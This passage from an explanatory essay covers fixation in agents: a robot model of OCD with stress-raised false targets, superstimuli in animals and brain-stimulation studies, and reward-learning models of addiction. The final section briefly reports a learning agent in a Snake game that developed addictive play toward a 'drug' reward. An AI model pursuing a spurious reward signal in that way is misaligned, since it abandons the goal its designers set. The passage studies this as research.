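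A robot with a target of 1,100 has an error signal that it can never bring to zero, which Pitman called the core problem in OCD, yet it lives about as well as a healthy one. This lack of obvious harm is more informative than the possible benefit because it shows that an uncorrectable error is not enough to cause compulsion. The error must also be strong enough, after the cue has amplified it, to outweigh the agent's other needs when they become urgent. Lewis and colleagues similarly conclude that a good target may be one the agent can never reach.

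### How stress can create a false target

In the 60 runs, the experimenters set the false target and it never moved. Lewis and Cañamero, in *A Robot Model of Stress-Induced Compulsive Behavior* (2019), built a version of the robot in which the target shifts with stress. This robot has three variables: energy, integrity and a single coat. Each has a target range in place of a single target, and the robot perceives no deficit while the variable is inside the range. A simulated stress hormone narrows the range. If the hormone level is H and the centre of the range is t, the range runs

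from t − 250 + H/4 to t + 250 − H/4

until H reaches 1,000, when it shrinks to the single value t.

For energy and integrity, t is 1,000. Lewis and Cañamero set it to 1,150 for the coat so that the robot could become compulsive. The bottom of the coat's range, which is its effective target, is then 900 + H/4. When H is below 400, this is less than 1,000 and grooming can satisfy the robot, but above 400 even a perfect coat counts as a deficit. The runs began with H at 500, which puts the effective target at 1,025, close to the 1,000 of a perfect coat. Under severe stress the target rises to 1,150, just below the point at which hunger could no longer interrupt grooming.

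The hormone responds to the robot's needs as well as affecting them, and this creates a loop:

1. Stress narrows the target ranges.
2. The robot perceives larger deficits, although its condition has not changed.
3. Each deficit releases its own signalling hormone, which strengthens the matching motivation.
4. The signalling hormones release more stress hormone, which decays slowly.

Physical confinement also releases the stress hormone. To cause stress, the experimenter covered the robot with a small plastic container when it first stopped to feed, so that it could eat while trapped, and removed the container once H had passed 1,200.

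In a run without confinement, the robot survived the full 20 minutes. Its stress stayed fairly close to the starting level but rose near the end, when its energy and coat fell. In a run with confinement and no further interference, stress stayed high long after the container was gone. The robot groomed excessively, neglected its energy and died after 17 minutes and 27 seconds. Lewis and Cañamero suggest that the loop can sustain itself at either low or high stress. When stress is low, the ranges are wide and the deficits are small, so little new stress hormone appears. High stress narrows the ranges, which produces enough perceived deficit to keep stress high. Removing the original cause of the fixation would then not be enough to end it.

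### Interrupting the robot

Lewis and Cañamero then tried four ways of interrupting a stressed robot, each in a single run. They modelled these on exposure and response prevention, a leading treatment for OCD. A patient in this therapy faces a trigger, such as dirty hands, and refrains from the usual compulsion with a therapist's help. In the robot version, the experimenter picked the robot up and put it down about five centimetres from the post.

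| When the experimenter moved the robot | Stress hormone | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Stayed high | Died after 17 min 27 s |
| When its coat reached 1,000 | Fell | Stopped by itself at a perfect coat after 850 s |
| When its coat passed 800 | Fell more slowly, to below 500 | Energy never fell below 400 |
| When its energy fell below 300 | Stayed high | Survived, still compulsive |
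| As soon as it began to groom | Rose to 1,804 | Survived, with its coat near zero |

Interruptions reduced stress only when they let the robot groom its coat first. Stopping the grooming when the coat level reached 1,000 cut out only the useless strokes. Stopping it at 800 left a larger coat deficit, which may be why stress took longer to fall, but it gave the robot more time to eat and kept its three variables closer together. Lewis and Cañamero judge stopping at 800 to be the better treatment.

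When the experimenter intervened only once energy was low, the robot survived, but the loop was not broken, and the large energy deficit was itself a source of stress. Preventing all grooming caused even more stress, because the coat stayed near zero and its deficit stayed close to the maximum. The robot would have groomed compulsively as soon as the experimenter stopped intervening. An emergency override that protects a machine's battery could therefore hide a fixation without curing it, and preventing the behaviour could strengthen the drive behind it.

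Six runs are too few to establish any of this. In the earlier experiment, healthy robots died in two of 20 six-minute runs, largely by chance. Chance could also explain a single death after 17 minutes, and the difference in how quickly stress fell under the two better treatments. The direction of the results still follows from the equations, at least for the ban on grooming, because a robot that can never groom must have a large coat deficit, which must release stress hormone.

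The comparison with therapy is also weakest for that result. Complete prevention comes closest to what patients attempt, but it raised the robot's stress the most, whereas the therapy helps many people. There are at least two reasons for the difference. A robot that cannot groom develops a real deficit, while a patient who skips a fifth wash already has clean hands. Patients' urges also weaken as they practise not acting on them, but the robot cannot learn that an unanswered urge is harmless. Lewis and Cañamero note that the robot cannot choose to resist, so somebody has to move it.

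### How well the robot matches the disorder

The closest match is in what happens after a task is finished. *Manifestation of Incompleteness in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD) as Reduced Functionality* (2011) reports that patients keep acting after completing a task, and links this to a missing stop signal. *Induction of compulsive-like washing by blocking the feeling of knowing* (2005) proposes a normal source for this signal. Washing and checking guard against possible dangers, and nobody can be certain that no danger exists. Since nothing in the surroundings can show that the job is done, the brain has to supply its own feeling of completion. In OCD this feeling is absent or too weak, so people can see that their hands are clean without feeling that they are.

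On this view, certainty is an unreachable target, and healthy people have this target too. They stop because something other than reaching it ends the behaviour. The healthy robot also usually stops grooming before it reaches its target, because another need becomes stronger than the need to groom.

*When Too Much Is Not Enough* (2012) examines whether OCD is a problem of starting, in which signs of danger trigger the behaviour too easily, or a problem of stopping. The robot's false target affects both, but mainly stopping. A target of 1,200 adds 200 to the deficit whatever the state of the coat. When the coat is at 200, this raises the deficit from 800 to 1,000, which makes little difference. When the coat is perfect, it raises the deficit from zero to 200, so the robot stays at the post and dies instead of leaving.

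Recordings of brain activity provide some evidence for an overactive error signal. Within a tenth of a second of making a mistake, people show an electrical response called the *error-related negativity*. *Non-invasive brain stimulation modulates neural correlates of performance monitoring* (2022) reports that this response is consistently found to be larger in people with OCD. A 2026 review, *Electrophysiological Correlates of Cognitive Dysfunction in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder (OCD)*, adds that it is often larger even when patients are as fast and accurate as anyone else, which suggests that the error signal itself is too sensitive.

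This does not show what Pitman's model requires, an error signal that continues after the person has done the task correctly. *Error‐Related Brain Potentials as Biomarkers of Pathology Severity and Treatment Resistance* (2026) compared 26 patients with 26 other people and measured brain responses to correct actions as well as mistakes. Patients with more severe OCD had larger responses to their mistakes, as the model would predict. But the patients who had responded least to treatment had smaller responses to correct actions, whereas a false error signal should have made them larger. A later brain response that researchers associate with awareness of having acted correctly was almost absent in the patients, which fits a missing stop signal better than a persistent error signal.

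The robot also lacks large parts of OCD. Many patients know that what they are doing is unnecessary but feel driven to do it anyway. *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* (2026) treats this split between insight and action as the hallmark of the disorder, and adds that the brief relief after each compulsion reinforces the compulsion. The robot has only one assessment of its coat, which is wrong, so it cannot have this insight. It does not learn from relief or develop rituals. It also shows little of the indecision that Pitman wanted to explain, because it can rarely detect two resources at once. Lewis and colleagues accept most of these limits and say that the model cannot yet predict which treatments will work.

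OCD may not have a single mechanism. *From Thought to Action* (Barahona-Corrêa, Camacho and colleagues, 2015) describes four or five groups of symptoms, including fears of contamination, aggressive thoughts with checking, and a need for things to be symmetrical or "just right". Brain imaging suggests that these groups differ biologically, and they can respond to different treatments. A false target is a natural model for the need to get something just right, but a less obvious one for a fear of causing harm.

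### Habit or purpose

Researchers have long disagreed about whether compulsions have a purpose. Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, describe two accounts. In the cognitive account, people wash or check to prevent something they fear, and the behaviour makes sense given how much weight they put on the danger. In the habit account, which Gillan and Robbins favour, a cue triggers a well-practised response regardless of what it achieves.

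The standard way to tell these apart is to make the outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour continues. In one experiment that Gillan and Robbins review, people with and without OCD learned to avoid electric shocks to each wrist by responding to warning signals. After the participants had practised at length, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. The patients kept responding to the warning for that wrist more than the comparison group did, although they rated a shock there as very unlikely. When asked why, many called it a habit, but some said they thought they might still get a shock. Gillan and Robbins take this as a hint that obsessions can be after-the-fact explanations for urges people don't understand.

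By the same test, the grooming robot is closer to the cognitive account. If an experimenter corrected its target to 1,000 while it was rubbing a perfect coat, its motivation to groom would drop to zero at the next calculation, a tenth of a second later, whereas a habit would continue. Like a creature of habit, though, the robot takes no account of whether its strokes still improve the coat. The distinction matters for design because checking an agent's targets would reveal a false target but miss a habit.

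More recent work has made the two accounts look less like alternatives. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, scanned 30 patients and 30 healthy people during a game of two-stage choices. Some rounds rewarded planning, because only coins of a particular colour counted, and others suited trial and error. The researchers modelled each player as having a planning system and a habit system, where whichever had been predicting more reliably took control. Patients relied more on habit, and in the model this resulted from greater uncertainty in their planning system. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2026) also argues that weak planning allows habits to take over, so evidence for one account is not evidence against the other.

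Those experiments used newly learned tasks. To study real compulsions, Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues (2026) followed 179 people for six weeks (*Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity*). Three times a day, participants reported on a compulsion they had chosen to track, such as a typical OCD behaviour, binge eating or checking their phone. Time spent on the compulsion was most strongly associated with the urge to do it, with a standardised association of 0.61, compared with 0.21 for obsessive thoughts and 0.15 for anxiety. Only urges and attempts to resist predicted compulsions at the next report, five hours later, and both effects were small.

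This is evidence against the idea that obsessions set off most compulsions from moment to moment. It does not settle whether the urges come from habit or from an error signal, because both theories predict urges. Teckentrup and colleagues also found that compulsions at one report poorly predicted compulsions at the next. A permanent error could produce this pattern if its effect depended on cues, just as the robot's false target has little effect until the robot meets a post. Five hours is also a long interval for predicting one report from the last, because in another study they cite, urges rose before a mental compulsion and faded within about a minute. Of the 179 participants, 123 had no diagnosis, and compulsions were more closely linked to obsessions and anxiety among those diagnosed with OCD.

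*OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty* (Geana, Boisseau and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different fault in the connection between small goals and large ones. The researchers gave 20 patients and a healthy comparison group a game with 210 arrows. Players earned a point for each hit on attackers launched from a hidden cannon, and a much larger reward for hitting a hidden spaceship with the last arrow. Each cannon's position gave a clue to where the spaceship was. After any shot, players could stay with the current cannon, for up to 30 shots, or move to a new one and learn more about the spaceship.

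Patients learned to hit the attackers almost as well as the other players, but they hardly ever left. They stayed at the first cannon for an average of 28.2 shots, compared with 22.6 in the healthy group, and by the seventh they were using nearly all 30. Their opening shots at new cannons also failed to improve, which suggests they were not using what they had learned to work out where the next cannon would be. This resembles the second kind of fixation, in which useful work on one need prevents work on a more important one, and which requires neither a false target nor a habit. However, the patients' last shots at the spaceship were only slightly less accurate than the other group's. They also saw fewer cannons because they stayed so long, so not leaving may explain some of their difficulty with the larger goal.

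## Superstimuli: cues and rewards stronger than the drive was built for

A false target keeps an agent working on a need it has already met. An external cue can have much the same effect on an agent with correct targets if the cue is stronger than any the drive was tuned for. Ethologists call such a cue a supernormal stimulus, or *superstimulus*.

The term comes from Niko Tinbergen, who offered animals painted dummies and counted their responses. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. They pecked about as often at a wooden head or a bill with no head as at a real head, but they pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands than at an accurate model. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey speckles preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy egg with black polka dots, even though it was so big that they kept sliding off.

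In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported an accidental case in which males of the beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* tried to mate with discarded brown beer bottles, which had small glass bumps on their surface. This behaviour meets the first test for fixation, because no amount of effort will produce offspring. The drive to mate and its target are normal, and the fault is only in what the beetle responds to.

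### Why a response can peak outside its normal range

The psychologist John Staddon argued in 1975 that natural selection can correct a response only to things that animals encounter. Suppose a bird often comes across pebbles smaller than its eggs, but never anything egg-shaped that is larger. Birds that prefer larger objects will make fewer mistakes, and the preference does them no harm until an experimenter gives them a giant dummy egg.

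If this is right, animals that regularly meet exaggerated signals should have better defences against them. Cuckoo hosts are a partial example. A cuckoo chick's begging calls sound like those of a whole brood of reed warblers, and the warblers bring it extra food. But in a model that Holen and colleagues published in 2001, hosts accept exaggerated signals only up to a threshold, because any further exaggeration reveals the parasite.

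Learning can produce a similar effect within one lifetime. In *peak shift*, an animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus but not to a similar one responds most strongly to a third, which differs from the unrewarded stimulus in the same direction as the rewarded one, but by more. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* explains peak shift in pigeons using two bell-shaped curves. Training with one colour of light creates a curve of excitation around that colour, and punishment with another creates a curve of inhibition around that one. The pigeon's response to a colour is the excitation minus the inhibition.

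For example, a pigeon might learn to peck at light of 550 nanometres but not at 570. If the excitation and inhibition curves both have a standard deviation of 20 nanometres and the inhibition curve is half as tall, the response peaks at about 544 nanometres, where it is 6 per cent stronger than at 550. At 500 nanometres, it is about a sixteenth as strong as at 550.

Peak shift of this kind therefore explains mild superstimuli better than extreme ones. The effect can be small. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees visited an unfamiliar stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one, but no more often. *Endless forms of sexual selection* distinguishes peak shift from *open-ended* gradients, in which the response keeps rising as the stimulus becomes more extreme. With an open-ended gradient, a sufficiently exaggerated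 dummy could always draw a stronger response than the real thing.

### What a strong cue does to a small deficit

The grooming robot's motivation rises linearly with the cue, so only the cue scale's maximum of 100 keeps it within bounds. If a designer leaves out that limit and the robot meets a post with a cue of 1,000, then with α at 0.05 the cue multiplies the coat deficit by 1 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 51. A deficit of 20 then produces a motivation of 1,020. With no food in view, hunger cannot reach that level before the robot dies.

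| Cue from the post | Multiplier | Coat deficit that outweighs any hunger, with no food in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 6 | 167 |
| 200 | 11 | 91 |
| 500 | 26 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 20 |

If the post works, a single stroke would remove the deficit and let the robot leave. But with an energy deficit of 400, the robot would turn back once its coat had lost about eight units, provided the post was still in view. It could keep making these short trips until it starved, with its coat still almost perfect.

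A post that only looks good is worse, because it traps the robot until the robot dies. An ordinary broken post can do the same, but at a coat deficit of 167 instead of 20. The beer bottle is a similar dummy, with the cue for mating but not the result.

### Cues that act without a need

The robot's rule multiplies the cue by the deficit, so a cue has no effect when the deficit is zero. This gives only limited protection against strong cues, because the robot's variables fall all the time and a deficit is rarely zero for long.

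An additive rule lacks even this protection:

motivation = deficit + β × cue

Setting the constant β to 5 gives the same motivation as the multiplicative rule when the deficit is 100. The two rules differ at smaller deficits:

| Deficit | Cue | Multiplicative rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| 20 | 100 | 120 | 520 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
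| 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 5,020 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

With the additive rule, a robot with a perfect coat will stay at an ordinary post until its energy deficit passes 500. A cue of 200, only twice the normal maximum, would hold it there until it died. The rule is still useful where food is scarce and unpredictable, because it makes an agent eat whenever it can, not just when it is hungry.

*On the neural computation of utility* (Shizgal and Conover, 1996) describes experiments in which rats chose between a squirt of liquid in the mouth and a train of electrical pulses to the lateral hypothalamus, a part of the brain where stimulation is strongly rewarding. The rats' needs affected the value of the liquid but not that of the pulses. Salt water drew rats away from the pulses when the rats were short of sodium, but not when they had enough.

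Fullness also affected the rats' choices. In another test, they chose between pulses alone and the same pulses with a squirt of sugar solution. One rat's preferences stayed stable for half an hour while a tube drained the sugar from its stomach. With the tube closed, its preference for the combination disappeared, and two other rats came to prefer the pulses alone. Need and fullness barely changed the value of the pulses.

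The rats could also add the two rewards together. One rat gave up sugar for a train of about 48 pulses, but needed 68 to give up sugar combined with 43 pulses. Shizgal and Conover conclude that the brain first adjusts each taste for the body's needs and then puts all rewards on a single scale, and that the electrode acts at this later stage. The stimulation therefore counts as a reward without being tied to any deficit, so no amount of it can satisfy the rat. In a learning agent rewarded for reducing its overall drive, the equivalent would be a fault that raised the reward signal without changing any deficit.

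### Rats that chose stimulation over food

In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one limited period a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Some rats pressed for stimulation instead of food, to the point of starvation. This meets the second test for fixation, and people often cite it as proof that a strong enough reward will override any need.

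The evidence for that is weaker than the story makes it seem. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, ran a similar test with 16 rats, first when they were thirsty and had a water lever, and later when they were hungry and had a food lever. The sessions lasted half an hour a day for four days. Eight of the rats almost stopped working for water, and later for food. The other eight kept drinking and eating at a steady rate.

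The rats that deprived themselves had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that runs through the lateral hypothalamus, or in the area it leads to. They had also pressed faster for stimulation before food or water was available, so Rossi and Stutz could not separate the effect of electrode position from that of reward strength. Shizgal and Conover's rats chose sugar almost every time when the pulses were weak, which suggests that strength matters.

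The stimulation also doesn't seem to switch hunger off. One early theory was that it imitates the signal of having eaten, and Routtenberg and Lindy suggested that it depresses appetite by changing body temperature and blood sugar. To test these ideas, Rossi and Stutz recorded when each rat stimulated itself and later delivered the same pattern of stimulation regardless of what the rat was doing, with only the food or water lever working. The rats ate and drank about as much as they did without stimulation, or more. They were still hungry and thirsty, and had neglected food and water only when they had to choose between those and stimulation.

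The short sessions may also have contributed to the starvation. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat access to stimulation day and night for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, or about 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping. A rat cannot live for 20 days without water, so it must have taken breaks to drink. One animal is weak evidence, but it suggests that an insatiable reward is most dangerous when the agent has little time to meet its other needs.

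### Stimulation that narrows choice to one reward

Later experimenters could control more precisely which cells they stimulated. In optogenetics, a virus makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, and a laser activates them through an implanted fibre. In *Optogenetic Excitation of Central Amygdala Amplifies and Narrows Incentive Motivation*, Robinson, Warlow and Berridge (2014) used this method on the central amygdala, which helps give events their motivational importance.

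The University of Michigan's *How sweet it is* (2014) describes an experiment in which rats had access to two levers that delivered identical sugar pellets. Each lever had its own eight-second sound, but one also switched on a laser for eight seconds. The rats ignored the other lever's pellet and worked only for the one paired with the laser, and they would also work much harder for it. They seemed to place no value on the laser by itself.

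Both pellets met the same need equally well, so a deficit can't explain the preference. The laser acted like a larger α for one lever and, as expected of a multiplier, had no effect when there was nothing to multiply.

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, offered rats a choice between sugar and cocaine. They paired one reward with a laser that stimulated neurons in the central amygdala, using sugar for five rats and cocaine for six. By the fourth day, the rats chose the laser-paired reward 87 per cent of the time, while control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, chose the two rewards about equally. The stimulated rats also kept poking the laser-paired hole during the eight-second pause after each reward, when poking earned them nothing.

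The researchers then replaced the reward with a metal rod that gave an electric shock when touched. The laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched it once or twice and stayed away. In 20-minute sessions, stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched each time and soon came back. When the researchers hid the rod behind a block, all five stimulated rats they tested climbed over the block to reach it.

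Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, confirmed the effect and traced it to a particular type of cell. Stimulating only the neurons with D1 dopamine receptors worked as well as stimulating all types together:

| Average shocks per rat per session | All cell types | D1 cells only | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 3, laser on | 13.9 | 14.5 | 1.8 |
| Day 4, laser off | 3.0 | 2.1 | Few or none |
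| Day 5, laser on again | 11.2 | 11.5 | Few or none |

The quick fall on the fourth day shows that most of the attraction depended on the laser being on at the time, and that the rats had learned that the rod hurt. They could have received the laser without the pain by staying close to the rod without touching it, but none did. A dummy rod that was paired with the laser but gave no shock attracted them no more than it attracted the controls.

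This is hard to fit into the drive formula, because the shock has a negative value and a simple multiplier should have made the rats avoid the rod more. Nguyen and Berridge suggest that the laser makes an object attractive only when the object is connected with a strong event, either pleasant or moderately painful. They think the rats wanted the rod but still disliked the shocks. Warlow and colleagues found that pairing the laser with a shock through the floor, which the rats could not avoid, increased their fear instead. Even so, the rod is the clearest case of wanting without need, because touching it did not improve any of the rats' regulated variables.

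Amplifying a reward does not guarantee that an animal will choose it. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption*, Fraser, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave rats two bottles for 30 minutes, and licks at one triggered a laser. The laser did not make the rats drink more alcohol when sugar, which they preferred, was also available. A laser that multiplied a reward's value would produce this result if the alcohol's value was too low to begin with.

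In other tests in the same study, rats that were not short of water drank more water when it came with the laser, and licked empty bottles to get the stimulation. These results look more like the effect of an additive cue, and they conflict with the finding that the laser has no value by itself. Individual differences may explain part of the conflict. Nguyen and Berridge found that about 60 per cent of their rats would work for the laser alone, while others never did, and that both groups were strongly attracted to the rod.

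Rats also differ in how much they will put up with for a laser-paired reward. Drake (2018), in *Robinson Lab Coauthors Study on Compulsive, Drug Addiction Behaviors*, describes another experiment with two identical sugar rewards, one paired with a laser. The researchers made the laser-paired reward a steadily worse choice by adding shocks, delays or extra work, or by making the alternative larger. About 20 per cent of the rats kept choosing it against their own interest, but most of the others switched to the alternative once the shocks became strong.

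### Superstimuli in people and in artificial agents

Writers often use "superstimulus" for anything people find hard to resist. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives chocolate and pornography as examples and treats art as a related case, because artists exaggerate features people already like to look at. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett has applied the idea to junk food and television.

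These examples are plausible, but few have the kind of evidence Tinbergen had. He could set a dummy beside the natural object and count pecks at each. It is less clear what natural object to compare chocolate with, and people may like it simply because it is rich in energy, in which case the drive is working as it should. To show that chocolate is a superstimulus and not just popular, a researcher would need evidence that it provokes a stronger response than its food value can explain, or that people keep eating it after their need is met when they would leave other foods.

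Identifying a superstimulus requires measuring the response as well as the stimulus. In 2006, Costa and Corazza compared 776 artistic portraits with photographs and found that the painters had made eyes and lips larger and rounder. This is good evidence that artists exaggerate these features, but it does not show that viewers respond more strongly to the exaggerated faces.

An artificial agent is easier to test than a person, because its designer can know which cues it met during tuning or training. *Endless forms of sexual selection* mentions artificial neural networks whose behaviour suggested that any system for recognising signals will have biases of this kind. Those networks model recognition, so they help explain where superstimuli come from, but they don't show whether a superstimulus would make an agent neglect its other needs. To test this, an experimenter could put a robot with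 a nearly perfect coat beside a post with a cue well above the normal range, and record whether the robot leaves before its energy becomes critical.

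## How learning entrenches a drive: models of addiction

A superstimulus controls an agent most strongly while it is present. When Nguyen and Berridge left their laser off, the rats they had drawn to an electrified rod mostly stayed away from it. A reward can control behaviour for much longer if it changes what the agent has learned or needs. Two models of drug addiction describe how this could happen. In the first, a drug corrupts the agent's estimate of the drug's value. In the second, the estimate is accurate, but each dose raises the agent's target, so the agent has a larger deficit later.

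### A prediction error that never reaches zero

Many learning agents store a *value* for each situation, which is the total reward they expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the agent works out a *prediction error*, the difference between what it got and what it expected, and corrects the stored value by a fraction of that error. Once the value is right, the error is zero and learning stops.

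In animals, brief bursts of dopamine seem to carry this error signal. A surprising reward causes a burst, but a fully predicted one does not. Cocaine raises dopamine by its direct action on the brain, so it can cause a burst even when the animal knew exactly what was coming. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built this into the learning rule:

δ = max(γ^d × (R + V′) − V + D, D)

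V ← V + η × δ

Here δ is the prediction error, R is the reward, V is the value of the situation the agent is leaving, and V′ is the value of the one it enters. The factor γ^d shrinks what comes later according to the delay d, and η is the learning rate. D is the extra dopamine from the drug. The "max" means that the error after a dose can never be smaller than D. (For food, D is zero and Redish intends the ordinary rule, in which errors can be negative, although the formula as printed would rule them out.)

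Suppose an agent has already learned that a dose brings a reward of 1, with no delay and nothing of value afterwards. Redish used R = 1 and D = 0.025 in one simulation, and a learning rate of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple. Food with a reward of 1 would now cause no error, and its value would stay at 1. The next three doses of the drug have a different effect:

| Dose | Value before | Error without the drug's dopamine | Error with it | Value after |
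|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0 | 0.025 | 1.0125 |
| 2 | 1.0125 | −0.0125 | 0.025 | 1.0250 |
| 3 | 1.0250 | −0.0250 | 0.025 | 1.0375 |

Each further dose adds 0.0125 to the value. The value reaches 2 after 80 doses and 6 after 400, although the drug is no better than it was at the start.

This growth depends entirely on the lower limit that "max" puts on the error, which keeps the error positive after every dose, however much the agent expected. Without that limit, the error would reach zero at a value of 1.025, and the drug would be only a slightly better reward than food.

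The agents in Redish's simulations choose each action in proportion to its value, so the drug takes over gradually. Against food with a value of 1, the drug would get 51 per cent of choices after the three doses in the table, 67 per cent after 80 doses and 86 per cent after 400. A larger alternative reward can still draw the agent away from the drug, but the alternative has to keep growing. Under a winner-take-all rule, the agent would choose the drug every time as soon as the drug's value exceeded 1.

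The simulated agents also cut back on both the drug and natural rewards as each choice became more costly, but drug use fell only about half as steeply.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit in a real brain, and tried a version in which all dopamine signals weaken by 1 per cent with each dose. The values then stayed finite, and the agents behaved much as before, perhaps because the weakening also lowers the value of food. In the example, the drug's value after 100 doses would be about 1.8 instead of 2.25, but food's value would fall to about 0.37 once the agent had relearned it, leaving the drug worth almost five times as much as food.

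### Testing the model with blocking

An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food will learn little about a light that later appears with the tone, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no prediction error to learn from. Psychologists call this *blocking*. If a drug always causes a prediction error, as Redish proposed, then blocking should not occur when the reward is a drug instead of food, and the light should gain value.

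Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 and found that blocking occurred with a drug reward too. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, reports this result and another that went against the model. Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The rats' behaviour did not fit Redish's rule, under which the remaining lever should have kept gaining value because even a small dose produces a positive error.

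Both results are evidence against the lower limit on the error, the part of the model that makes values grow. The model's prediction about dopamine has more support. If learning cannot cancel the drug's effect, dopamine should rise at the cue for cocaine and again at the cocaine itself. Both rises occur in trained rats, but later work found them in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in reward, whereas the model has a single signal.

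The model may describe only some animals. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, tested rats with food and with nicotine. All the rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine, but those that responded strongly to nicotine did not. This would fit the fact that most people and animals that take drugs do not lose control of their use, but the evidence comes from one subgroup and one drug.

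Evidence of blocking with cocaine would not rule out every model of distorted learning. In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), Dezfouli and colleagues extended Redish's rule with a reward threshold that rises after long exposure to the drug. Their version predicts that cocaine will show blocking.

Gambling can become an addiction without a drug to supply D, so learning must be able to go wrong in other ways. Redish describes a model in which agents learn differently from wins and losses. After a win, the agent raises the value of the situation it has identified. After a loss, it classifies the situation as a different kind instead. A gambler who loses on a Tuesday might conclude that Tuesdays are unlucky and still value gambling on other days as much as before. In simulations, these agents were especially susceptible to near misses and surprising wins.

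### A target that rises with every dose

Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, start from the idea that reward is a fall in drive. In their model, cocaine raises a regulated variable that probably reflects the effect of dopamine on neurons in the nucleus accumbens. A dose is rewarding as long as this variable is below its target, so the drug satiates, and an agent that has had enough will wait before taking more. The trouble develops over days:

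1. The variable is below its target, and the agent perceives a deficit.
2. A dose quickly reduces the deficit, which rewards the agent.
3. The same dose raises the target slightly.
4. The drug wears off, and the variable falls much faster than the target does.
5. The agent now has a larger deficit than it had before the first dose.

The agent here can reach its target every time, unlike the grooming robot with a coat target of 1,200, but the target rises each time it does. The body also clears cocaine faster when there is more of it, so a target twice as high takes roughly twice as much cocaine an hour to maintain.

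Keramati and colleagues mainly wanted to explain the results of experiments by Ahmed and Koob in the late 1990s. Rats that could press a lever for cocaine for one hour a day took a low and stable amount. Rats with six hours a day took more and more, until their intake was 200 per cent greater than that of the one-hour group. Researchers later found that rats' use escalates only if they have a minimum amount of daily access.

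In the simulations, that minimum was about three hours. Some invented figures show how a threshold can arise. Suppose the target rises by 7 units for each hour of access and falls by 1 unit for each hour without, but never below its original level:

| Daily access | Rise | Possible recovery | Change from day to day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 23 | None, because the target recovers fully |
| 3 hours | 21 | 21 | None |
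| 6 hours | 42 | 18 | +24 |
| 12 hours | 84 | 12 | +72 |

The figures also show that an agent's history affects its behaviour. With three hours of access a day, a new agent stays at its original target, but an agent whose target has already risen stays at the higher level. Keramati and colleagues predict the same for rats, so two rats with the same current access would take very different amounts of cocaine if the target had already risen in only one of them.

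Recovery is slow because one hour of access cancels many hours of abstinence. In the invented figures, 25 days with six-hour access raise the target by 600 units. Cutting access to one hour a day then lowers it by 16 units a day, so full recovery takes 38 days. In the published simulation, five weeks of limited access were not enough to return the target to its starting level. Real rats also reduced their intake gradually when Ahmed and Koob cut their access from six hours a day to one, and faster when the cut was to one hour a week.

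Keramati and colleagues tested a more specific prediction on 21 rats. In earlier models of this type, a rat takes another dose as soon as its drug level drops below a threshold. In the new model, the rat keeps the level fluctuating around a target, so with large doses it waits until the level is well below the target. If the dose then becomes smaller, one press will not make up the shortfall, and the rat should press several times in quick succession. The experimenters cut the dose to an eighth of its original size halfway through a two-hour session. The first two intervals between doses after the cut were significantly shorter than the later ones, as the new model predicts.

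This is good evidence that rats regulate their cocaine level around some target, but not that the target rises. Keramati and colleagues admit that they have no objective measure of the deficit apart from drug-taking, so they infer a higher target from higher intake and then use it to explain that intake. One proposed physical sign of a raised target is a loss of D2 dopamine receptors. Researchers have found this loss in people addicted to cocaine and in monkeys after long use, but not consistently in rats whose use had escalated.

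The model also implies that cocaine is not rewarding to an animal that starts without a deficit, yet most laboratory rats learn to take it. Keramati and colleagues suggest that life in a bare cage leaves a rat's reward system understimulated, so the deficit exists before the first dose. This is plausible but hard to test without rats that are immune to cocaine for comparison.

### Artificial agents that abandon their goal

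Both models come from work on animals, but researchers have also produced similar behaviour in artificial agents. In 2018, Behzadan and colleagues had a simple learning program play Snake with a "drug" seed alongside the ordinary food, and found that it could develop an addictive way of playing. This early demonstration was weak because it involved a single small game.

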